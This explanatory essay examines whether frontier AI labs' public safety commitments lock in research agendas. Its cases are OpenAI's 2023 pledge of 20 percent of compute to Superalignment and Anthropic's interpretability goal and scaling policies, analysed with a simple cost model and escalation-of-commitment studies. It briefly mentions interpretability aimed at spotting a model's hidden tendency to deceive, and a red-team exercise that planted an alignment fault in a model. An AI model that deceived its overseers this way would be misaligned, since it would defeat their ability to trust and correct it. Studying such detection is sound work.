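# Public research commitments by frontier AI labs and whether they lock in safety research agendas

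## What a public research commitment is and what lock-in would mean

A public research commitment is a company's published promise or goal to fund, pursue or achieve something in research. The two best-known examples in AI safety come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025).

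Both companies announced research goals years before anyone could know whether the research would work. Does announcing a goal make it harder for a company to change course when the evidence changes, or do companies drop these goals so easily that announcing them doesn't constrain their research?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute is the processing capacity they use to train, run and study those models, supplied by very large numbers of specialised chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, developing stronger models and making models safer. Gan's reference scenario gives 5 percent to safety research, 50 percent to stronger models and 45 percent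 to customers. Gan assumed these shares rather than measuring them, but they give an idea of how large a promise of 20 percent for safety research sounded.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Current methods rely on people judging a model's work, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this difficulty to that of a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. These computations depend on billions of numbers produced by training, and even the developers do not know in detail how those numbers yield an answer. As an example of a small success, Amodei notes that when a user asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can trace internal steps from "Dallas"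 to "Texas" and then to "Austin". The larger hope is to find a tendency to deceive, which might not show in a model's answers.

### Four kinds of commitment

An input pledge is a commitment to supply resources, such as OpenAI's 20 percent of compute, whatever the research yields. A dated target is a research result to be reached by a stated date, like Anthropic's goal for 2027. A conditional commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if models reach a stated level of capability. For example, under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic published in September 2023, a model able to assist in making biological weapons would require stricter protection against misuse and theft. A non-binding public goal is an aim that a company publishes and reports on while keeping the right to change it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, is a list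 of dated safety goals of this kind.

The labels overlap. OpenAI's announcement paired its input pledge with a dated target, to solve the core technical problems within four years. Amodei's target for 2027 is also only a goal by his own wording. The kinds of commitment differ in what an outsider could hold the company to and how much of that the outsider can see.

Outsiders can read the number in an input pledge but can check little about how the lab meets it. Compute can be counted in principle, and Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from its everyday use by customers. Telling safety research from research that makes models stronger is harder, because the same experiment may do both. Company accounts help only a little. Gan infers from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than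 serving paying customers, but that figure doesn't separate safety research from everything else. The base of the percentage also matters. A fifth of the compute a lab holds on a given day is a fixed quantity, so if the lab's total doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, that quantity falls to 5 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after two.

Outsiders therefore learn whether a team received its share only if insiders disclose it. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for *Fortune*, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that OpenAI never delivered the computing power.

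Anyone can see whether the date set for a target has passed and whether the company claims success, but it is harder to check whether the company has met the target. Amodei attached no numbers to "reliably" or "most", and nobody has a complete list of a model's problems from which to calculate the share detected. Researchers can partly test detection by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced an alignment problem into a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such exercises allow results to be scored against a known answer, but only for the kinds of fault that people think to plant. A footnote to OpenAI's 2023 announcement said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that OpenAI had solved it. This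 left the judgment to outsiders but gave no procedure for reaching it.

A conditional commitment has a trigger and a response, and the response is much easier to observe. For example, Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the stricter set that its policy required for more capable models. But even a model's developer may be unable to tell whether the model has met the trigger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished.

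Outsiders learn of smaller lapses mainly when the company reports them. In an October 2024 review, still posted on its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The commitment was also less firm than many readers had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote in the older policy that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards.

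A promise about safeguards can also be a research commitment, because a company may have to invent the safeguards after promising them. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen what users send to a model and what it returns. The policy therefore influenced research as well as product launches.

The public record is fullest for the goals that Anthropic calls non-binding. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former Roadmap entries, preserves each goal's original wording, target date and outcome, and in many cases the company's initial confidence. In one entry, Anthropic promised to finish an internal report on how long it keeps customer data by April 1, 2026, and it records finishing on March 29. Outsiders can verify what the company promised and when it said it finished, but they cannot read the report. The public Roadmap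 also has redactions. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

A firmly worded commitment is not necessarily easier to check than a loosely worded one. OpenAI's pledge included a specific number, but outsiders could verify almost nothing about it. Anthropic says its Roadmap is not a hard commitment, yet it publishes a dated log of every change.

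### When persistence counts as lock-in

Agenda lock-in occurs when a lab keeps spending on a line of research after the evidence favours another, because changing course has become difficult. Persistence alone is not lock-in, since a programme may continue on its merits.

Anthropic's interpretability research shows why lock-in is hard to identify. In 2023 Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can follow, "a big, risky bet", and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. In October 2026 it reported that evidence from interpretability featured in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. More than three years of steady work is consistent with a company locked in by its announcements, but also with one whose bet was paying off. The bet is about two years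 older than the goal for 2027, so the goal could explain at most why the work continued, not why it began.

Anyone arguing that a public commitment caused lock-in therefore has to show that evidence favoured changing the research agenda, that the lab continued the work anyway, and that the announcement appears to be the reason.

Evidence meets the test only if it suggests that the same people and chips would have done more good elsewhere, and if it was available to the people deciding at the time. A setback alone is not enough, because setbacks are ordinary in research and a lab that quit at each one would finish nothing. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's researchers were blocked for a while because most single neurons in a language model responded to a jumble of unrelated concepts. They and others then turned to the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal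 activity as a combination of a few features that people may be able to name. Anthropic used it to find over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model. How much those features help with safety is a separate question, but stopping when progress was blocked would have been a response to difficulty, not to a better alternative.

Effort here means what a lab spends on research, rather than how it describes that research. A lab can keep a goal on its website long after the staff have moved to other projects, or drop a team's name while its members continue the same work. Outsiders rarely see budgets, so they rely on published papers, job advertisements and employees' accounts, which are only rough guides. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team, created in 2023 to do the work that the 20 percent was meant to support, released a paper that December, yet Kahn's sources say management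 kept turning down the team's requests for chips.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because a lab may continue for reasons unrelated to its promise. Its leaders may still believe in the work, or customers may pay for it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially in industries that especially value being able to explain decisions, which would be reason enough to continue without a public goal. Better evidence that an announcement mattered would be managers citing it to argue against a change, or a company keeping a programme until the target date and then promptly cutting it. A company might also stretch the meaning of a goal to claim success. The most useful comparison is probably with a rival that saw the same evidence, had promised nothing and changed course sooner, though this is imperfect because rivals also differ in their staff and beliefs.

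Public research commitments are meant to resist some kinds of change. Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as a "forcing function", meaning a stated requirement or deadline that makes an organisation prioritise a task. A goal that the company could drop without consequence would not have this effect. The kind of change matters, however. Anthropic expects its goals to shift as its understanding of the risks develops, but undertakes to avoid weakening them "because we simply can't execute". This distinction is sensible but hard for outsiders to enforce, because a company that has lost interest in a programme can usually attribute the change to something it has learned.

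### The opposite error

The opposite error is premature abandonment, in which a company drops a worthwhile programme because its promise did not bind it. Showing this takes as much care as showing lock-in, because the work must still have deserved support, the effort must have fallen away, and the promise must have failed to protect it. The obvious candidate is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded less than a year after announcing it, but someone would still have to argue that the team's work deserved support. By Kahn's account, OpenAI's leaders responded to the criticism by describing an approach with much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. A defender could call that a change of mind about research, though a critic could answer that it came after the company had already given the team too few chips.

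A firmer promise makes a lab less likely to abandon any research programme, whether good or bad. An input pledge partly avoids this problem because it fixes the amount of resources and leaves the method open. OpenAI stated in the same announcement that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". Gan's simulations offer some support for this approach. In them, committing a constant share to safety before knowing how safety research will work had little downside, unless the safety work also made models more capable. The simulations use a stylised model of a single regulated lab, so the result is suggestive at best. A dated target that names its method, such as Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability, leaves less room to change methods. If a different method turned out to detect problems better, Anthropic could make its models safer and still miss the goal.

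Abandonment probably also comes to light more often than lock-in. Researchers who lose their chips may resign and talk to reporters, as happened at OpenAI. Researchers whose programme is no longer justified keep their jobs and continue publishing, which looks like diligence from outside. A shortage of documented lock-in cases is therefore only weak evidence that lock-in is rare.

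## How a public promise can hold a research programme in place

An announcement can prolong a research programme by making it more damaging to end, or by making the case for ending it look weaker to the people who decide. This could happen in several ways at an AI company, and more than one can apply at a time.

The most familiar mechanism is embarrassment. Perhaps a few dozen people notice when a lab quietly drops an internal project, but when it drops a goal that its chief executive published, journalists and rivals can compare the old statement with the new one. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has described this mechanism in discussing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The damage can outlast the bad press, because people who remember a dropped promise are less likely to believe the next one, and labs make many promises that they want governments and employees to believe.

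A published goal also coordinates people inside the company. Suppose a lab announces that it will find most faults in its models by examining their internal computations. The training team starts saving the data that interpretability researchers need, engineers build tools for examining very large models, and release staff leave time for the results. Each group can plan because it expects the others to keep to the goal. To change course, the lab must then persuade several groups to drop their plans at once and agree on new ones. A private plan would have some of this effect, but after publication every group knows that the others have read the same goal.

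Hiring also holds a programme in place, but more slowly. A lab that advertises a research goal attracts people who believe in it and know its methods, so after a few years many of the people best qualified to judge the programme joined because of it. Their skills also lose value if the lab changes methods. Dustin Sleesman, a management researcher who studies failing projects, told Delaware Public Media that "a sense of identity gets wrapped up into the project". Whole companies can behave this way too. When deregulation brought Pan American World Airways into financial trouble, it sold more profitable businesses so that it could remain an airline.

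The leader who announced the goal has a personal stake as well. Amodei set out Anthropic's 2027 target in an essay under his own name, so a decision to drop it would also be a judgment on whether he had been right. People tend to put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for choosing it, a pattern called escalation of commitment. This can happen without an audience, since leaders may want to prove to themselves that they chose well.

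Outsiders may also plan around the goal. A doctoral student may pick a topic that depends on the lab's tools, a charity may stop funding work that the lab has promised to do, and a regulator may draft rules that assume a certain test will exist. All of them lose something if the lab changes course, and some will complain. Delaware Public Media's report describes the same pattern in construction, where a project becomes very hard to stop once residents have moved, businesses have relocated and thousands of labourers have started work.

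### A simple model of lock-in

Suppose a lab is working on one safety agenda when a better one appears. Let G be what the lab would gain over the next few years by switching, as its leaders would value it if they judged the evidence fairly. Let S be the ordinary cost of switching, including retraining researchers, rebuilding tools and abandoning half-finished experiments. S excludes money already spent, which the lab cannot recover either way. Let R be the reputational loss, in trust, staff morale or standing, from visibly dropping a public commitment.

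A lab that announced nothing switches when G is greater than S. A lab that publicly committed itself to the old agenda switches only when G is greater than S + R. The announcement therefore changes the decision only when

S < G < S + R.

Inside this band, the evidence favours the new agenda even after accounting for the ordinary expense and disruption of switching, but the lab keeps its old agenda because it made a promise. This band is agenda lock-in, and its width is R. An announcement can also raise S by drawing more teams into the plan, but the example below holds S fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

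In this invented example, a team has 40 researchers, S is $15 million, and R is $30 million. The table gives the outcome for three possible gains, in millions of dollars.

| Gain from the new agenda (G) | Lab that announced nothing | Lab that announced the old agenda | Effect of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stays | Stays | None |
| 40 | Switches, 25 better off | Stays | Lock-in |
| 60 | Switches, 45 better off | Switches, 15 better off | Same research, at a higher cost |

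When the gain is 40, the leaders of the committed lab compare it with a total cost of 45 and keep the promised agenda. This is the right decision for the company, given what a reversal would cost it, but safety research loses an improvement worth 25 after switching costs. Lock-in therefore doesn't require leaders to be stubborn or dishonest.

Poor judgment widens the band. If the leaders who chose the old agenda undervalue the new one by b, they switch only when G exceeds S + R + b. If b is 10, the threshold in the example rises from 45 to 55. A more flexible announcement would lower R but might not lower b. Having someone else judge the evidence should reduce b.

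The same R can protect safety research from the rest of the company. Suppose no better agenda exists, but the product division wants the 40 researchers, and the leaders estimate that moving them would be worth $40 million more. As before, switching costs $15 million. Without a promise, the leaders move the team. With one, moving the team would cost $45 million in total, so they leave it in place. The arithmetic is the same as in the case of lock-in, because R in this simple form doesn't depend on the reason for leaving. Letting labs reverse public goals without penalty, to keep research flexible, would also remove this protection.

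How much protection R gives depends on how much more the researchers could earn for the company in other work. If they would be worth an extra $200 million in the product division, a reputational cost of $30 million would not keep them in safety research. A lab's leaders probably see a smaller difference in value between two safety agendas than between safety research and a successful product. A promise that would be moderately embarrassing to break could therefore be too weak to stop the product division from taking the team, but strong enough to stop the team from switching to a somewhat better safety agenda.

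The lab could avoid this if R, the loss of reputation from a reversal, depended on the reason for the change. Suppose that R is 5 when better evidence explains the reversal and 30 when the lab moves the researchers to products. The lab would then change agendas in response to evidence for any gain above 20, but would move the researchers to products only for a gain above 45. An input pledge achieves some of this because it leaves the method open. If the lab has instead set a dated target that names a method, it has to rely on its audience to tell a real change of mind from an excuse.

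### Experiments on escalation of commitment

R and b would be hard to measure directly at an AI lab, but researchers have long run experiments on how people decide whether to continue a failing project. This work began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students role-played allocating development money at a company whose income was falling. Some students chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would receive extra funding. Others learned that somebody else had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either better or worse than the other, and decided how to allocate a further sum. Students committed the most money to the chosen line when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

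The comparison with students who inherited the decision is essential, because putting more money into a struggling project can be sensible. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) point out in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* that experimenters usually cannot define the correct amount to reinvest, so they use people with no responsibility for the first decision as a more or less impartial benchmark. The same comparison could help in judging an AI lab. For instance, one could ask what a newly appointed research director would do with the programme.

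Staw's result has not held up consistently. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to 365 people, about 50 percent more than in the original study. Participants divided $20 million between the two product lines and gave more to whichever line was doing well. Being responsible for the first choice made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and failure (p = 0.70). The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly small effect.

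Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication, arguing that Staw's hypothesis concerned responsibility and that writing a justification might also improve people's memory of the material. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to isolate responsibility, but a company that announces a research goal nearly always publishes its reasons, so Staw's original procedure is closer to an AI lab's situation. If the written justification produced some of his effect, public explanations might contribute to lock-in, but this replication cannot show whether they do.

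Other replication attempts give Staw somewhat more support. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for his findings in a preregistered test, meaning the researchers fixed their plan in advance. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists a 2022 replication with mixed results. Personal responsibility probably leads people to persist under some conditions, but the effect is not reliable enough to assume that every leader who announced a research goal will defend it too long.

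*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a broader review of the causes of escalation. It used meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, on a field then more than 35 years old. People tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the original decision, when they had already spent heavily, when the project was near completion and when failure threatened their self-image. They escalated less when they had information about what else the resources could achieve. This last finding applies directly to research labs, where the alternative to a programme is often a vague idea that nobody has costed. A meta-analysis has the weaknesses of the studies it combines, however. The combined effects would look too large if journals published successful experiments more readily than failed ones.

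In three experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that participants responsible for a failing choice did not search selectively for information that supported it. In two experiments, however, these participants rated evidence for further investment more favourably, which partly explained why they invested more. This bias in judging evidence is b in the model. If the finding applies to labs, leaders may read every paper critical of their favoured method and still give the criticism too little weight. They could therefore seem open-minded to outsiders, and to themselves, while undervaluing the alternative.

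#### Whether an audience makes people persist

Changing course is embarrassing only if other people think worse of someone who does it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner tested whether they do in three preregistered experiments (*Staying the Course*, 2021). Participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. Those who read that the executive finished the inferior product rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence than those who read that the executive abandoned it. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and statistically uncertain.

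The second experiment tested these opinions with real money. Each of 602 participants could send part of a cash bonus to another player, knowing only whether that player had chosen to continue or abandon the failing product. Participants entrusted 29 percent more money to players who continued than to players who abandoned it. This is evidence that R exists, and that it can arise even when the reversal would have been the better business decision. The trust was partly justified, since people who chose to continue in the third experiment returned 15 percent more money than people who chose to stop.

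The third experiment also tested whether people persist because others are watching. Some of its 1,589 participants knew their partner would see their decision, while others knew it would stay private. The odds of continuing were about 5 percent higher when the decision was public (95 percent confidence interval from 16 percent lower to 32 percent higher), so the experiment did not detect an effect. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have internalised how others would judge them. Sleesman and colleagues likewise found that public evaluation had little relation to escalation, although they noted that researchers had neglected social causes in favour of psychological ones.

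These results suggest that observers penalise reversal, but there is little experimental evidence that publicity makes people persist more than they would have in private. If the same is true of research directors, a lab might keep to an unannounced programme almost as firmly as to an announced one. However, the experiment is a weak guide on this point because its online participants had no earlier promise to break and risked only small sums. A chief executive who drops a published goal faces an audience that will remember the goal and can quote it.

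#### Groups and new decision-makers

Research labs make decisions in groups, and Whyte (1993) found that escalating commitment to a project was more frequent and more severe when groups made the decisions. Discussion within a team that formed around a published goal may therefore be a poor check on the programme.

A more promising remedy is to have someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. Kenneth Dunegan tested this in a working organisation rather than a classroom and found conditional support. Simonson and Staw (1992) proposed making withdrawal less threatening, for instance by assuring decision-makers of confidentiality. A public commitment makes this remedy difficult, because its visibility is supposed to give it force. Evidence for other remedies is also fragile. The FORRT atlas entry *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to reproduce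 the 1992 study's results on holding people accountable for their decisions.

### Audience costs in foreign policy

Political scientists have studied public reversals more directly, because governments often make threats they would rather not carry out. In 1965 the American diplomat George Ball warned President Lyndon Johnson that, after heavy casualties in Vietnam, the United States could not stop short of its full aims "without national humiliation". In Ball's example, R grows as the commitment deepens.

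James Fearon turned this idea into a formal theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments in a crisis can each back down, attack or escalate further. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down incurs an "audience cost", because voters or political rivals at home punish the retreat. A government may create audience costs on purpose, because an opponent who knows that retreat would be politically damaging has more reason to believe the threat. Similarly, a lab that wants recruits to believe it will fund safety research for years can gain credibility by stating that goal publicly, which makes a later withdrawal embarrassing.

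Real crises are poor tests of this theory because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid making empty threats. To get around this problem, Michael Tomz ran a survey experiment for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out from the start. In the other, the president threatened to use force against the invader and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Because the invasion ended the same way in both versions, this difference measures the penalty for inconsistency.

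The size of the penalty depends on the explanation for the reversal. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz report a similar experiment in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). The president lost much less approval among respondents who learned that new information had prompted the change of course. Here R depends on the reason for reversal, which helps research labs because they can often point to a published result. However, survey respondents take the president's explanation as given, whereas people who follow an AI lab may have to work out whether its explanation is true.

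### How promises become requirements

An announced goal can also gain force because other people plan around it, even when embarrassment plays no part. In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente called this process the promise-requirement cycle. Researchers and companies make promises about a technology to win money and attention. If enough people accept a promise, firms and funding bodies put it on their agendas, and the researchers are then required to deliver the promised result. Their sponsors specify the requirement in more detail, which sets new tasks, and work on those tasks leads to new promises.

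Moore's law, an example discussed by van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip, shows the mechanism across an industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate and projected that the trend would continue. Chipmakers came to treat the projection as a schedule. Each company expected its competitors and suppliers to keep to it and feared falling behind, so no single company could comfortably abandon it.

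In van Lente's account, an accepted promise both obliges researchers and protects them, since sponsors tolerate early failures in work whose purpose they have already accepted. This matches the double role of R in the model. Because the account rests on historical case studies, it shows how a promise can become a requirement but not how often this happens, and forgotten promises leave fewer records for historians to study.

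A similar cycle could occur in AI only if outsiders started relying on the promised research. For example, if regulators or customers came to expect the interpretability evidence in Anthropic's system cards, the company would find it harder to stop producing that evidence, even if another kind of test had become more informative.

### How often corporate pledges bind

Corporate climate targets are a useful comparison because thousands of companies have set them voluntarily, with numbers and dates attached. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), tracks 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020. Of these, 88 companies, or about 8 percent, missed their targets. Another 320, or 31 percent, stopped reporting on their targets and disclosed no final outcome. The remaining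 companies, about 60 percent, met their targets.

Jiang and her co-authors then found that companies that missed their targets saw no significant fall in share price, worsening of media coverage or drop in environmental ratings. Yet companies had gained better coverage and ratings when they announced the targets. In the model's terms, they benefited at the start and later faced an R close to zero. Under those conditions, a promise is unlikely to cause lock-in, but it is also unlikely to protect the promised work.

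The success rate may overstate companies' efforts. The pandemic reduced economic activity in 2020, which may have helped some companies meet targets they would otherwise have missed. A company can also meet an emissions target through business changes that have little to do with its climate efforts. The figures are therefore better evidence of what happens to companies that miss their targets than of how hard companies tried to meet them.

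The closest comparison within AI is the voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House, beginning in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score for this was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies received zero.

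These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say how, for security reasons, would still receive zero. The commitments were also broad. In one, companies promised to prioritise research on the risks that AI poses to society, which a lab could satisfy with almost any safety agenda. The scores therefore don't prove whether a company kept its word or whether the commitment changed what its researchers worked on. The study does show that companies that sign the same text can give outsiders very different amounts of evidence that they are keeping to it.

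### What to expect of research goals

The findings suggest that voluntary corporate goals usually lapse when few people track them. The climate targets that disappeared in Jiang's study had numbers and dates, so precise wording is evidently not enough to create a large R. Somebody must also be watching when the date arrives. An AI lab's research goals are likely to have the least force where only insiders can see the effort behind them, as with a share of compute.

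Lock-in is more plausible where a goal names a particular method, the leader who announced it is still in charge and the lab has hired a team around it. Even then, the experiments suggest that lock-in would affect how leaders weigh evidence rather than make them refuse to look at it. A locked-in lab would probably acknowledge negative results but describe each as a temporary obstacle. If a new leader keeps the programme after a fresh review, that is better evidence of its merit than continued support from the person who founded it.

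There is good reason to doubt that findings about students, voters and manufacturers carry over to AI labs. Staw's participants could see from a table of earnings that they had failed, whereas a research programme can go years without clearly succeeding or failing. The leader responsible for it can therefore explain away bad news more easily, so escalation might be stronger in a lab than in the experiments. But the lab's audience could weaken escalation, because many of the people who follow its safety research are researchers themselves, and scientists often respect a colleague who abandons an idea after a careful negative result. A lab that published such a result might gain standing with them, which would make R negative.

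The stakes inside a frontier lab are also much larger than in any of these studies. A lab can move researchers and chips from a safety programme straight to building its next commercial model, and the pressure to do so may grow whenever a competitor releases something better. None of the experiments offered participants a profitable alternative whose value grew while they were deciding.

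## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the team's work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

### What the wording promised

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the same announcement, in slightly different terms. In the opening lines, it introduced the team and dedicated the compute "to this effort", which reads like a budget for that team. Further down, it added the four-year period and said the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It also called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute", so the longer version lets other teams use the same compute.

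OpenAI did not say whether it was measuring compute in chips, hours of chip time or calculations performed. A new chip does far more calculations in an hour than one from a few years earlier, so a team with a fifth of the chips could do much less than a fifth of the calculations if its chips were old.

"Secured" is equally vague. Labs reserve capacity from cloud providers well before anyone installs the machines. If OpenAI counted those reservations, the 20 percent applied to a total larger than all the compute it was running in July 2023, perhaps several times larger. OpenAI didn't publish the total under either definition, so outsiders couldn't calculate how much compute it had promised.

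The words "to date" limit the promise to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left them out when it reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years". A reader could easily take that to mean the base would grow as OpenAI bought more chips. Leike also left them out when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

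The four years run to July 2027. OpenAI set no schedule within them, so it could have supplied the compute evenly, all at once or mostly at the end.

The pledge is clearest about its purpose, which was aligning superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on problems like misuse, disinformation and bias. That sentence describes the team's work rather than the compute, but OpenAI treated aligning superintelligence as separate from making ChatGPT safer and pledged the compute to the former, so the pledge does not cover both.

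### A fixed amount in a growing company

As an invented example, suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute, enough for its first year, and that its total then triples every year. Under the most literal reading, the pledge is a fixed 20 units, or 5 units a year if OpenAI spreads them evenly over four years. A more generous reading treats the secured compute as a set of machines and reserves a fifth of them for all four years, which gives 20 units every year. Many people understood the pledge even more generously, as a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has each year.

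| Year | OpenAI's total | 20 units, spread evenly | A fifth of the 2023 machines | A fifth of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

Under the most generous reading, OpenAI promised 40 times as much compute as under the most literal one. Slower growth would narrow the gap, but OpenAI's compute has been growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the company used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. That was a larger share than a year earlier, so OpenAI's supply was growing faster than the world's.

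The lack of a schedule also matters, because safety research done early can reduce the risk from every later model. In Gan's simulations, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent when the extra safety compute comes from customers' share and mostly arrives early. The 75 percent is an assumption, and the size of the fall depends on the simulation model. But a lab that postpones most of its safety compute to the final year loses some of the benefit of starting early, even if it eventually provides the full amount.

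### What the team received

Kahn's half a dozen sources said OpenAI's leaders withheld the compute without ever announcing a decision to do so. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment got its share through this process. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra capacity for new projects, called "flex" compute, but leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

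The team also never learned how the company meant to count the 20 percent. One source told Kahn that the promise could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. With the invented numbers above, this last schedule would leave 14 to 17 units for the final year, or about half a percent of OpenAI's compute that year. Without a schedule, an executive could turn down a request in any quarter without clearly breaking the pledge, since the company could make up the difference later.

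Kahn's sources gave different accounts of when the compute shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was withholding compute even while Sutskever, who co-wrote the announcement, sat on its board, and his later loss of influence explains only part of the shortage. Both accounts may be true, since the shortage could have existed from the start and worsened after November.

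The anonymous sources may be biased, since researchers whose requests were refused have a motive to describe the refusals harshly. They also had good reason to hide their names, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. After resigning, Leike wrote under his own name that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He confirmed the shortage but gave no percentage to show its size.

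Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That alone is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it sounds, because the team existed for about ten months of a four-year pledge. An even schedule would have supplied only about 4 percent of the secured compute by then.

In 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI that drew on internal documents. Tech Brew's summary of it puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. If that means 1 to 2 percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the time, the team received between one and two units, less than half of what an even schedule would have given it. If OpenAI was counting machines rather than calculations, the old chips would make the shortfall worse. Some of the documents were memos by Sutskever, who was in a position to know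 the figure, but Tech Brew does not attribute it to them.

The 1 to 2 percent figure matches the early years of the slowest schedule that Kahn's source imagined. Under that schedule, OpenAI was not yet behind, but it then disbanded the team that would have used the remaining compute.

### The end of the team and what replaced it

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. AIwire had reported in 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment, so the company was breaking up its main group of alignment researchers as well as a new project.

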